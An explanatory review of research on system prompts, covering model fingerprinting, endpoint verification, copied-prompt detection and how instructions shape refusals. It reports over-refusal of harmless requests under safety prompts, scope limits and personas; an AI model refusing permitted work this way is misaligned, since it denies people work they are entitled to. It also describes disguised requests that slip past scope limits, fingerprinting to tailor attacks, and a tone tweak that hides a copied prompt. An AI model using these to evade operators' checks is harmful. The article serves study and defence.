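# System prompts: their effect on model behaviour and on identifying the model behind a service

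## System prompts, model identity and how a model is recognised from its answers

A system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys a language model places before the user's message. It may contain a name for the assistant, a tone, a list of permitted subjects, today's date or a description of the available tools. The model processes the instructions and the user's message as one text and generates its reply as a continuation of it. Changing the instructions can therefore change the reply even though the model itself, the billions of numerical weights that training produced, stays the same.

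System prompts can make it hard to work out from outside which model a service runs, because the same model can answer the same question very differently under different prompts. In an invented example, someone types "How do I get a coffee stain out of a shirt?" to a model whose system prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant." The reply might be to rinse the stain from the back with cold water, work in some liquid detergent, wait ten minutes and wash the shirt as usual. A telephone company then puts the same model on its website with the instruction "You are Robin, the Larkfield Mobile assistant. Discuss only bills and phone plans, in one sentence." The same question now gets the reply "I can only help with Larkfield Mobile bills and plans." Someone who saw only the two replies would have little reason to think that one model wrote both.

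### Who writes the instructions, and who sees them

Several parties can add such text to the same request. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, "system" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from the customer who builds an application on the model, and "user" messages from the person typing. Developer instructions outrank the user's, and OpenAI's outrank both. Researchers generally call both system and developer messages the system prompt. Companies that host somebody else's model also routinely add their own text, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe in *AgentProv* (2026).

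OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them, and that even developers may not know its system messages exist. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for the Claude models, the Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Anthropic publishes only one version for its current models, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which programs call a model directly. The same Claude model can therefore answer under one set of instructions in the app and under a different set, or none, through the API.

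A hidden prompt is a system prompt that a provider adds without the knowledge of the person querying or auditing the service. Billing records sometimes reveal one. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that the question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 on xAI's Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same on every message. Parikh could not see what the extra text contained, or tell whether it was added by xAI or by OpenRouter, the marketplace that handled the calls. An ordinary bill does not rule out added context, because five other models gave the correct date, which they could only have guessed without outside information, even though the bill covered only the question.

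### What "the same model" can mean

In the loosest sense, a model's identity is its family, a group of models with shared ancestry, such as Meta's Llama models. In a stricter sense, it is the exact version, one set of trained weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) calls this a checkpoint and distinguishes it from an endpoint, which is one address at which one provider serves a model. Altered copies fall between family and exact version. A quantised copy stores the same weights with fewer bits each, which makes it cheaper to run but may make its answers worse. A fine-tuned descendant starts from the original weights and is trained further.

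*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower unit, the "instance", which consists of the weights, their quantisation, the system prompt and the sampling settings that control how random each reply is. By that definition, the stain-removal assistant and Robin are different instances.

Suppose a host sells "Llama 3.3 70B" but runs a four-bit copy of it under a hidden prompt. The endpoint should pass a test of model family, and also a test of version that allows for compression. It should fail a test for the exact original weights, and it could fail a test of the instance because of either the compression or the hidden prompt. All these verdicts are correct, but a buyer told only that "the model did not match" could not distinguish minor rounding of the weights from fraud. Any test result therefore has to specify whether it concerns the family, the version, the exact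 weights or the instance.

Whether an identification tool should identify a modified model as the original depends on who is using the tool. Richardeau and colleagues ran an existing tool on "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to disable refusals of harmful requests. The tool generally identified each one as the original, safe model. That is the correct answer for a company looking for unlicensed copies of its work, but a serious failure for a regulator who approved the safe version.

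A model's public name does not identify the exact system behind it either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that one name can cover changing weights, prompts, filters and hardware. Over two months, they analysed 11,600 responses for each of six OpenAI model names, recording the label that OpenAI attaches to identify the configuration behind a response. The name with the fewest labels, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different ones, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what makes the label change, so these counts do not prove that the weights or the answers changed. However, with so many labels per name, a caller cannot use the label to confirm that today's system is the one somebody tested last month.

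### From replies to a verdict

An outsider usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read replies but can't see the weights, the settings or the system prompt. They therefore have to identify the model from its habits. When many models are asked to name a smell, "lavender" is a common answer, but a model that answers "petrichor" tends to give the same answer when asked again. A probe is a query chosen because different models answer it differently, and a model's fingerprint is a stored record of how it tends to answer a set of probes.

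Parikh's method shows the whole procedure in a simple form. The investigator first puts everyday one-word questions to every known model, several times each, and stores the counts. The same questions then go to the unknown service. For each answer that comes back, the investigator estimates how likely each candidate model was to give it:

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer, N is the number of its stored answers to the question, and V is the number of distinct answers across all the models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps the estimate above zero for an answer the candidate has never given. With invented figures of N = 8 and V = 20, a candidate that gave "petrichor" six times scores 6.1/10, or 0.61, and a candidate that never gave it scores 0.1/10, or 0.01, so that one answer favours the first candidate by 61 to 1. The method adds up the logarithms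 of these estimates over all the answers and picks the candidate with the highest total. With forty answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of Parikh's trials, where guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time.

The telephone company's prompt would defeat this, because Robin would decline to name a smell. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), the best-known early tool, therefore looks for probes whose replies should differ widely between models but stay much the same for one model under different system prompts and settings. Instead of relying on stored fingerprints, *AdaptPrint* (2026) has the candidate models answer under one common system prompt and picks the one whose replies most resemble the service's. The comparison is still fragile, because the service's own hidden prompt may have shaped its replies.

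Identification means deciding which of many models is answering. Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether an endpoint serves the one model it claims to serve. In Bruckner's version, the verifier collects a reference fingerprint from a trusted deployment of the claimed model, sends the same probes to the endpoint, and measures the distance between the two sets of answers, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The verifier accepts the claim if the distance is at or below a fixed threshold. If the model's weights are public, the trusted deployment can be a copy on the verifier's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be the vendor's official API. Wang and colleagues note that this still allows a check on resellers.

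The two tasks can give different results for the same endpoint. Parikh compared 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same models and found that 22 gave detectably different answers. Of those 22, 18 still matched their claimed model more closely than any other of the 94. These 18 had the right model name, but something about the serving differed, such as whether the model reasoned before replying.

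Identification also depends on the list of candidates. A closed-list method assumes that the true model is on the list and always returns the best match. In Parikh's audit, four endpoints claimed to serve Qwen3.5 122B, which was not among the 94 candidates. Parikh left them unscored; the method could only have matched them to a different model. An open-list method can also return "none of these". This setting is more realistic, because new models appear constantly, but much harder. Richardeau and colleagues picked the right instance out of 237 with 77% accuracy from 32 queries when every target was on the list. When a tenth of the targets were missing from the list, their detector caught 41% of the missing ones, and only 23% of its "unseen" verdicts were right.

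### False alarms, misses and AUC

A verification test makes a false alarm when it rejects an endpoint that serves the claimed model, and a miss when it accepts one that does not. Papers differ on which of these errors they call a "false positive". Wang and colleagues use the term for rejecting an honest provider, so a low false-positive rate is good for providers. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it for accepting a false claim, so a low rate is good for buyers.

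Suppose a test gives each endpoint a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and rejects anything above 5. Three endpoints with substituted models score 9, 7 and 4. Four endpoints with genuine models score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The test misses one of the three substitutes and raises a false alarm on one of the four genuine models. Raising the threshold to 6.5 would remove the false alarm, and lowering it to 3.5 would remove the miss, but no threshold removes both errors.

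The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case (here, a substitute) scores above a randomly chosen false one (here, an honest endpoint). The substitute scores higher in 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the honest endpoint that scored 3 acquires a hidden prompt that makes its answers look strange and raises its score to 8, the false-alarm rate doubles to two in four and the AUC drops to 9/12, or 0.75, even though no model has changed.

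In a large audit, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. If four out of 100 endpoints serve a substitute model, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about five of the 96 honest endpoints and correctly flag at most four.

### Who wants to know, and who has reasons to hide it

Buyers have the clearest reason to identify the model behind a service. They often buy access through a host, reseller or marketplace rather than from the model's maker, and Bruckner notes that a provider who secretly serves a cheaper model, a heavily quantised copy or an older version keeps the difference in cost. Auditors have caught such substitution, including an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that served Google's Gemma 4. Buyers may also want to know which model an own-brand product is built on. For example, the company Writer sells Palmyra X5 under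 its own brand without disclosing which existing model, if any, it started from. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, which shows that they answer alike but not that one descends from the other.

Auditors, regulators and researchers need to know whether a finding still applies to the system in use. In April 2025 a routine update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so, as Ristea and Mavroudis observe, researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their results still held. According to Richardeau and colleagues, a regulator who recognises a deployed instance as one already evaluated can reuse the old results and skip a full audit.

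Model owners use identification techniques to look for unlicensed copies and descendants of their models. The same techniques can help fraud investigators. Liu and colleagues note that criminals have built automated fraud systems on text from language models, and tracing that text to a model may at least narrow down which company could hold records of the criminals' account.

Attackers want to know which model a chatbot uses because many attacks work best when tailored to one version. If the model has public weights, Pasquini and colleagues explain, the attacker can download a copy and search for harmful inputs at leisure. If it is proprietary, the attacker can test attacks on the vendor's own API, where the target's rate limits and monitoring don't apply. Security testers use the same methods, but with permission.

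That gives an honest operator one good reason to conceal the model, and there are commercial reasons too. A firm that sells another company's model under its own brand (a white-label product) may not want customers to go straight to the supplier, or competitors to learn something about its costs from its choice of model. A dishonest reseller conceals the model because the fraud fails once the buyer can identify it. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a shop protecting its brand and a reseller passing off a cheap substitute can both write the same instruction never to reveal the model's maker.

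## How much system prompts change what a model writes

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the next step begins. If s is the system prompt, u the user's message and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

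P(y₁ | s, u) × P(y₂ | s, u, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | s, u, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The system prompt appears in every factor, so it can influence every word of a reply. It also influences later words indirectly, through the words already written. If Robin's instructions make "I can only" the most likely opening, that opening then makes a list of laundry steps very unlikely.

The system prompt's priority over the user's message comes from training, since the formula treats both as earlier text. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn this priority and no separate program enforces it, so it can fail by accident or under attack.

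Mu and colleagues' own experiments showed how much training matters. They took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on example conversations and on pairs of replies in which one followed the instructions better than the other. The retrained model followed system prompts better than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's much larger R1 on every benchmark they tried. R1's published template puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without any marker to identify it, and Mu and colleagues infer that obeying system prompts was not a major priority for DeepSeek. How much the same instructions change a model's replies can therefore vary greatly between models.

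Classifier-free guidance can also strengthen a system prompt's influence without any training. It computes the next-token probabilities with and without the system prompt, then exaggerates the difference. This made the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B follow system prompts better on most of the benchmarks, but it brought little improvement to the version the researchers had already trained.

### One model under three prompts

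Measuring how much a system prompt changes a model's replies requires keeping the model and the questions fixed and changing only the prompt. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*. They wanted to help owners of commercial system prompts find out whether somebody had stolen them, so their method tests for a copied prompt and does not identify the model.

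Each of the eight benchmarks had three prompts: an original, a "clone" and an unrelated prompt. For medical exam questions, the original described a clinical reasoning assistant that lists the key findings, ranks the possible diagnoses, explains its reasoning and then answers. The clone gave the same instructions in different words. The unrelated prompt was also about medicine but described a different job, designing courses for medical students.

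The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. The original and the suspected copy could each run on any of the four, which makes 16 pairings per benchmark and 128 in all. Each pairing used 250 questions and three prompts, with three replies for each combination of question and prompt. That gives 2,250 replies per pairing and 288,000 in total.

A small program then turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues asked how much of the variation in these similarity scores went with the choice of prompt. The measure, called eta squared or the share of variance explained, is

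η² = variation between the prompts' averages / total variation

Suppose two replies under prompt A score 0.9 and 0.8, and two under prompt B score 0.7 and 0.6. The overall average is 0.75, and the squared distances from it sum to 0.05. If every reply had scored its prompt's average (0.85 for A, 0.65 for B), the squared distances would sum to 0.04. The prompt therefore explains 0.04/0.05, or 80%, of the variance. The remaining 20% is variation among replies under the same prompt.

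In the real data, the prompt explained 24.4% of the variance on average; by statistical convention, anything above 14% is a large effect. The average covers seven benchmarks. Chen and colleagues excluded the legal-contracts benchmark from this analysis because a loading error had paired its prompts with general reading-comprehension passages.

The figure depends on which prompts were compared, and it does not mean that a quarter of the words changed. One of the three prompts described a different job from the other two, and three prompts for the same job would probably have explained less. The prompt was the only factor in the analysis, so there is no matching figure for the model. The analysis therefore cannot show whether changing the prompt affects replies more or less than changing the model does, which is the comparison that matters most for identification.

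The share was 1.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, but 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A prompt has most influence where the model has many acceptable ways to reply. Many MMLU questions have one accepted answer, which a model gives in much the same way whatever its instructions. GSM8K problems also have one correct answer, but the replies include the working, and models set it out differently under different prompts.

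### Recognising a copied prompt

To test a suspected copy, the owner sends the same questions to the original service and to the suspect, and averages the three replies to each question. The owner also collects replies under the unrelated prompt. For each question, the score is

gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A positive gap means the suspect's replies are closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's are. The subtraction is needed because two replies to the same factual question resemble each other under almost any instructions.

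When both services ran on the same model, the AUC averaged 0.876, ranging from 0.967 for Claude to 0.796 for Qwen. When they ran on different models, it averaged 0.725, ranging from 0.845 for copies running on Claude to 0.665 for copies running on Qwen. A prompt's effect is therefore still partly detectable after a change of model, but how detectable it is depends heavily on the model running the prompt.

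The method failed completely for some combinations. For short verdicts on whether a film review was positive, the AUC was 0.239 when the original ran on Claude and the copy on GPT-4o mini. A score that far below 0.5 means the unrelated prompt usually looked more like the original than the real copy did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's unusual way of writing very short answers, and conclude that the method works reliably across models only when replies are longer than about 50 tokens.

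Rewording the stolen prompt did not hide it. GPT-4o mini rewrote the copied prompts at three levels, from swapping synonyms to a complete rewrite. With Claude running both services, the AUC stayed at or above 0.889 on all six benchmarks tested. Changing the style of the replies hid the copying far better. Chen and colleagues put a short addition in front of the copied prompt and repeated the test on Claude with 50 questions each from MMLU and MNLI, the latter of which requires a short judgement on whether one sentence follows from another.

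| Text added before the copied prompt | AUC on MMLU | AUC on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.792 | 0.958 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |
| Instruction to use a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |

A single sentence about tone reduced detection on MNLI from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. When a reply is only a few words long, tone makes up much of what the program can compare. On MMLU, the same sentence made almost no difference. The test covered only one model and two benchmarks, so it shows that such a sentence can hide the prompt, but not how often it would or whether a change of tone could also hide the model.

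The method declares a service a copy if more than half of its gaps are positive. Copies produced a positive gap on 78.6% of questions. If the questions are independent, using 25 of them should catch more than 99.9% of copies, and Chen and colleagues say their results matched this outside the failing combinations. That figure doesn't measure false accusations, however. Chen and colleagues expect an innocent service's gaps to average about zero. If half of those gaps were positive, the same test would flag about half of all innocent services, so an owner would need a stricter threshold before accusing anyone.

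Choosing better questions also helped, raising the AUC from 0.878 to 0.980. Chen and colleagues ranked 125 MMLU questions by how much the answers differed between the original prompt and unrelated ones, then used the ranking to choose among 125 others. Someone trying to identify a model needs questions whose answers change little with the system prompt, which LLMmap looks for.

PROMPRINT, a method presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, works from much less text. It recognises a prompt from the first word the model writes under it. In the formula at the start of this section, the first token is the only one that depends solely on the system prompt and the user's message.

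### How reliably models obey

These measurements compare whole prompts, but operators usually care whether a model follows particular rules, and it may not do so even when no instructions conflict. Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the system prompt of a real text-adventure game, then sent messages that triggered them. All five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did much better than GPT-4o. Real prompts collected from two public libraries of custom assistants contained an average of 5.1 such rules, so many operators are probably relying on more rules than models of that generation could follow consistently.

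Models obeyed the system prompt much less often when the user contradicted it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of formatting rules that could not both be followed. For example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The tests combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs, and each rule in a pair was tested in the system prompt. Given one rule alone, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the rate at which they followed only the system prompt's rule ranged from 9.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised GPT-4o to 64% on the simpler versions of the tasks, the study's best result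 for conflicting rules.

The failures followed patterns. Geng and colleagues also put both conflicting rules in the user's message, so that neither had priority, and recorded which one each model preferred. All six models leaned towards lower case over capitals and towards more than ten sentences over fewer than five. But they differed on word count, and Qwen2.5 strongly favoured answers under 50 words while Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300. When a model doesn't follow its system prompt, it may be falling back on its own habits, some of which differ between models. Investigators therefore have a reason to try conflicting instructions as probes, though this experiment did not test whether doing so would identify a model.

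Later models do much better, at least on a different test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, running each configuration five times. In a typical conflict, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks for it. The models upheld the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, and succeeded 96.6% of the time when the user's request was compatible with it. Among the configurations reported in detail, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. Models available only through their makers' services averaged 88.7%, ten points more than models with public weights.

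The rise from the earlier figures partly reflects an easier test. Geng and colleagues counted a success only when the model produced text that met the system prompt's rule, whereas McCauley and colleagues, who all work at the security company HiddenLayer, used scoring under which a refusal can satisfy a prohibition. Both studies limited each test to one user message, so neither can show whether models follow the system prompt less as a conversation gets longer. Mu and colleagues tested longer conversations and found that models followed their instructions less as more unrelated exchanges came between the system prompt and the final request.

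Obedience also depended on the kind of rule. Models kept to rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any of their tools only 53.2% of the time. Across the models, obedience fell slightly, from 85.8% to 83.1%, when the user's request conflicted with a rule indirectly, such as by asking for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" was forbidden. Grok 4.20 dropped by ten points.

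The wording of a rule made a larger difference. McCauley and colleagues wrote each rule at three levels of strictness and tested each version against users who openly asked the model to break the rule. The first version only stated the rule. The second added instructions such as ignoring attempts to override it, and the third also told the model how to refuse.

| Model | Rule only | With warning against overrides | With dictated refusal |
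|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

To pass at the level in the last column, a model also had to give the prescribed refusal. Some models may have kept the original rule but refused in their own words, so the drop does not prove that more models broke it. For an outsider, this means that the same hidden rule can be almost absolute on one model and weak on another, and that a sentence or two of extra wording can close much of the gap.

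### What personas change

Many system prompts assign a persona, such as "You are an expert in biology", because operators hope it will improve the answers. Most of the evidence suggests that a persona changes the style of a reply more reliably than its correctness.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. On the MMLU benchmark, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores open-ended replies out of ten, long expert personas raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 points and also improved writing and role-play, but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points. In one example, Mistral 7B without a persona correctly calculated that two dice have a 35/36 chance of totalling at least three. With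 a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes that total less than three, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Consistent with this, models trained more heavily on system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU, and their refusal rates for harmful requests changed more. The explanation is still a guess, because the experiments measured only the models' outputs.

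Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found less damage. They tested nine models with public weights on 27 sets of factual, mathematical and logical questions. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of persona. But telling the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

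That number will look bad even if most of the names and colours are harmless, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst result among 12 names or six colours for each model and task. Their separate analysis of average effects still found that irrelevant details caused a significant loss. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

The two studies used different models, questions and personas, so they don't directly contradict each other. Other evidence suggests that the model accounts for a large part of the difference. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared accuracy with no persona against the average under ten personas. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points and GPT-4o mini gained 1.6, while GPT-OSS 120B changed by only 0.3. A Qwen model with extra training on African languages and content lost five to six points under every persona. The choice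 of persona mattered much less. Llama gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points under all ten, so a professor's supposed knowledge cannot explain most of the improvement. Hu and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona, whatever its field, improved those models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, which Hu and colleagues attributed to the extra text in the prompt.

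The effects on style are more consistent. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. Overall quality barely changed, but personas regularly made replies show deeper expertise and less clarity. Language models scored the replies and may favour longer or more technical ones, so part of the apparent depth may be jargon.

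Studies disagree on whether a persona makes a model worse at following other instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), personas raised most models' scores for carrying out tasks but consistently reduced strict compliance with instructions. The models were generally better at copying a role's register than at answering from its point of view. A pilot experiment in *PersonaFactory* (2026) found no loss of compliance when it gave the model a persona, although the intended style was clearly recognisable. In the same pilot, describing the user to the model cut replies to about half their usual length. Either kind of prompt could interfere with an identification method that relies on length or tone.

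System prompts can also suppress habits that a model picked up in training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for quirks in which a model applies a pattern from its training data where it does not belong, then repeated the search in Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts added. The quirks became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but they did not disappear. The prompts' detailed instructions may have counteracted them directly, or the additional text alone may have been enough. A fingerprint built on such quirks from a bare API could therefore fit the same model poorly when it runs under a long system prompt.

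## What restrictive and defensive instructions do to answers

Many system prompts restrict what the model may do. A scope limit keeps the assistant to one subject, as in "Answer only questions about our product." A safety reminder instructs the model to refuse dangerous requests. A secrecy rule forbids it to reveal its instructions or the name of the model. All of these can also remove answers the operator wanted to keep. Someone trying to identify the model loses a clue with every missing answer, but may gain one from the refusal that replaces it.

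### Scope limits

Operators limit an assistant's scope partly to protect their budget and reputation. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) points out that users may otherwise use a specialised assistant as a cheap general-purpose one, at the operator's expense. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives an example of the regulatory risk. If an assistant that should only explain how to configure a clinical research platform answers a user who asks for a diagnosis, the operator may be in breach of regulations even if the diagnosis is right.

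Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistants keep to the scope set by their system prompts in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank's helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden tasks and gave a fallback reply for everything else. Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. A language model also rewrote every exam question to look like a request within the assistant's scope. In an invented example, a chemistry question for the bank's helper might be rewritten as a security question that a customer must answer to unlock an account.

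| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

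GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused almost no questions and mostly ignored the scope limit. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a model can respect the limit while refusing few of the questions it should answer. The first column counts any reply other than a refusal as acceptance, so it does not measure the quality of the answers.

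Longer system prompts made models refuse more off-topic questions, but also accept fewer legitimate ones, and the size of that drop depended on the model. Lei and colleagues started with only the first paragraph of each system prompt and added the other seven one by one. Mistral's refusals of disguised questions rose from 6.8% to 76.6%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 90.6% to 71.7%. Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 18.4% to 70.7%, while its acceptance of legitimate questions fell by only three percentage points.

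Reminding the model to focus on the system prompt, in text placed after the user's message, had equally uneven results. It raised Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4% and kept its acceptance of legitimate questions above 98%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised refusals from 37.3% to 93.8% but cut acceptance of legitimate questions from 96.7% to 56.6%.

Going by these figures, Qwen3 235B would probably refuse to discuss a coffee stain, as Robin did, but Llama 3.1 8B might well explain how to wash the shirt. A limit can also weaken during a conversation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53.0% immediately after answering a disguised off-topic question.

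### Safety reminders

A safety reminder meant to make a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) measured both effects with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process) and 200 similar requests that are unsafe. A safety prompt raised a Qwen3.5 model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more requests) and its refusals of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more).

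Signal detection theory can show whether a model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart or has simply become readier to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means the model is more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. With the *PsychoSafe* figures, d′ rises only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while c falls from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse.

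System prompts usually seem to change how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts expressed eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Average c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.30 under the prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under those that put answering first. All 13 models showed a difference in this direction. Differences in d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, were smaller and varied from model to model. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, but left d′ at about 2.4.

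Even so, the prompts changed only a minority of replies. Refusals made up 20.8% of replies under the refusal-first prompts and 15.5% under the others. These shares are approximate because the automatic labels matched a human checker's on only 69% of 105 replies from the three proprietary models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth also compare the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the model, which Chen and colleagues' work on copied prompts did not do. Their test statistics imply that the choice of model accounted for about 40 times as much of the variation in c as the choice among the eight priorities. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the models ranged from one with four billion parameters to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others answered 850. Also, none of the prompts restricted the model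 to a single subject. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's readiness to refuse may remain recognisable under an ordinary safety reminder.

Older tests of false refusal may no longer reveal much about how readily models refuse harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models, each as the opening message of a conversation, and found the classic tests close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell recent models apart. Training is another possible remedy for harmful replies, besides safety prompts. After the *PsychoSafe* researchers trained the Qwen model to refuse appropriately, it turned away only 3.6% to 9.2% of harmless requests across the system prompts they tried.

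### Personas and false refusals

An instruction can affect refusals without mentioning safety. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a persona leads a model to refuse a harmless task. The study covered 16 models with public weights and 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was.

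When models were given personas, false refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. Rates varied widely between models. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never did. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen generally refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues repeated the offensiveness task without a persona to isolate its effect. The persona had raised the refusal rate by 12.4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 14.1 for Llama 3 8B and 17.3 for Qwen1.5 32B. Without it, Llama 2 13B still refused about three-quarters of the time, while Qwen1.5 32B never refused. Several other models rarely refused with or without a persona.

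Refusals also varied with the kind of persona. In a regression that controlled for model, task and wording, the coefficient was 2.62 for a Black person, 2.18 for a White person, 1.31 for a Muslim and 0.06 for a man. These coefficients are changes in the log-odds of refusal, so 2.62 multiplies the odds by about 14 compared with the reference persona. The offensiveness task had a coefficient of 4.16, which multiplies the odds by about 64 compared with the logic task. The model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the question. The researchers conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

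Their own figures may overestimate it too. In the persona wordings they list for the logic task, they ask how a particular person would label the sentences. If the offensiveness questions took the same form, a model that declined to guess what a Black person would find offensive was not making the same mistake as one that refused to rate a text at all. The automatic detector also counted every reply that began with "No," as a refusal, although that is a natural way to begin an answer to "Would a Muslim person classify this as…?"

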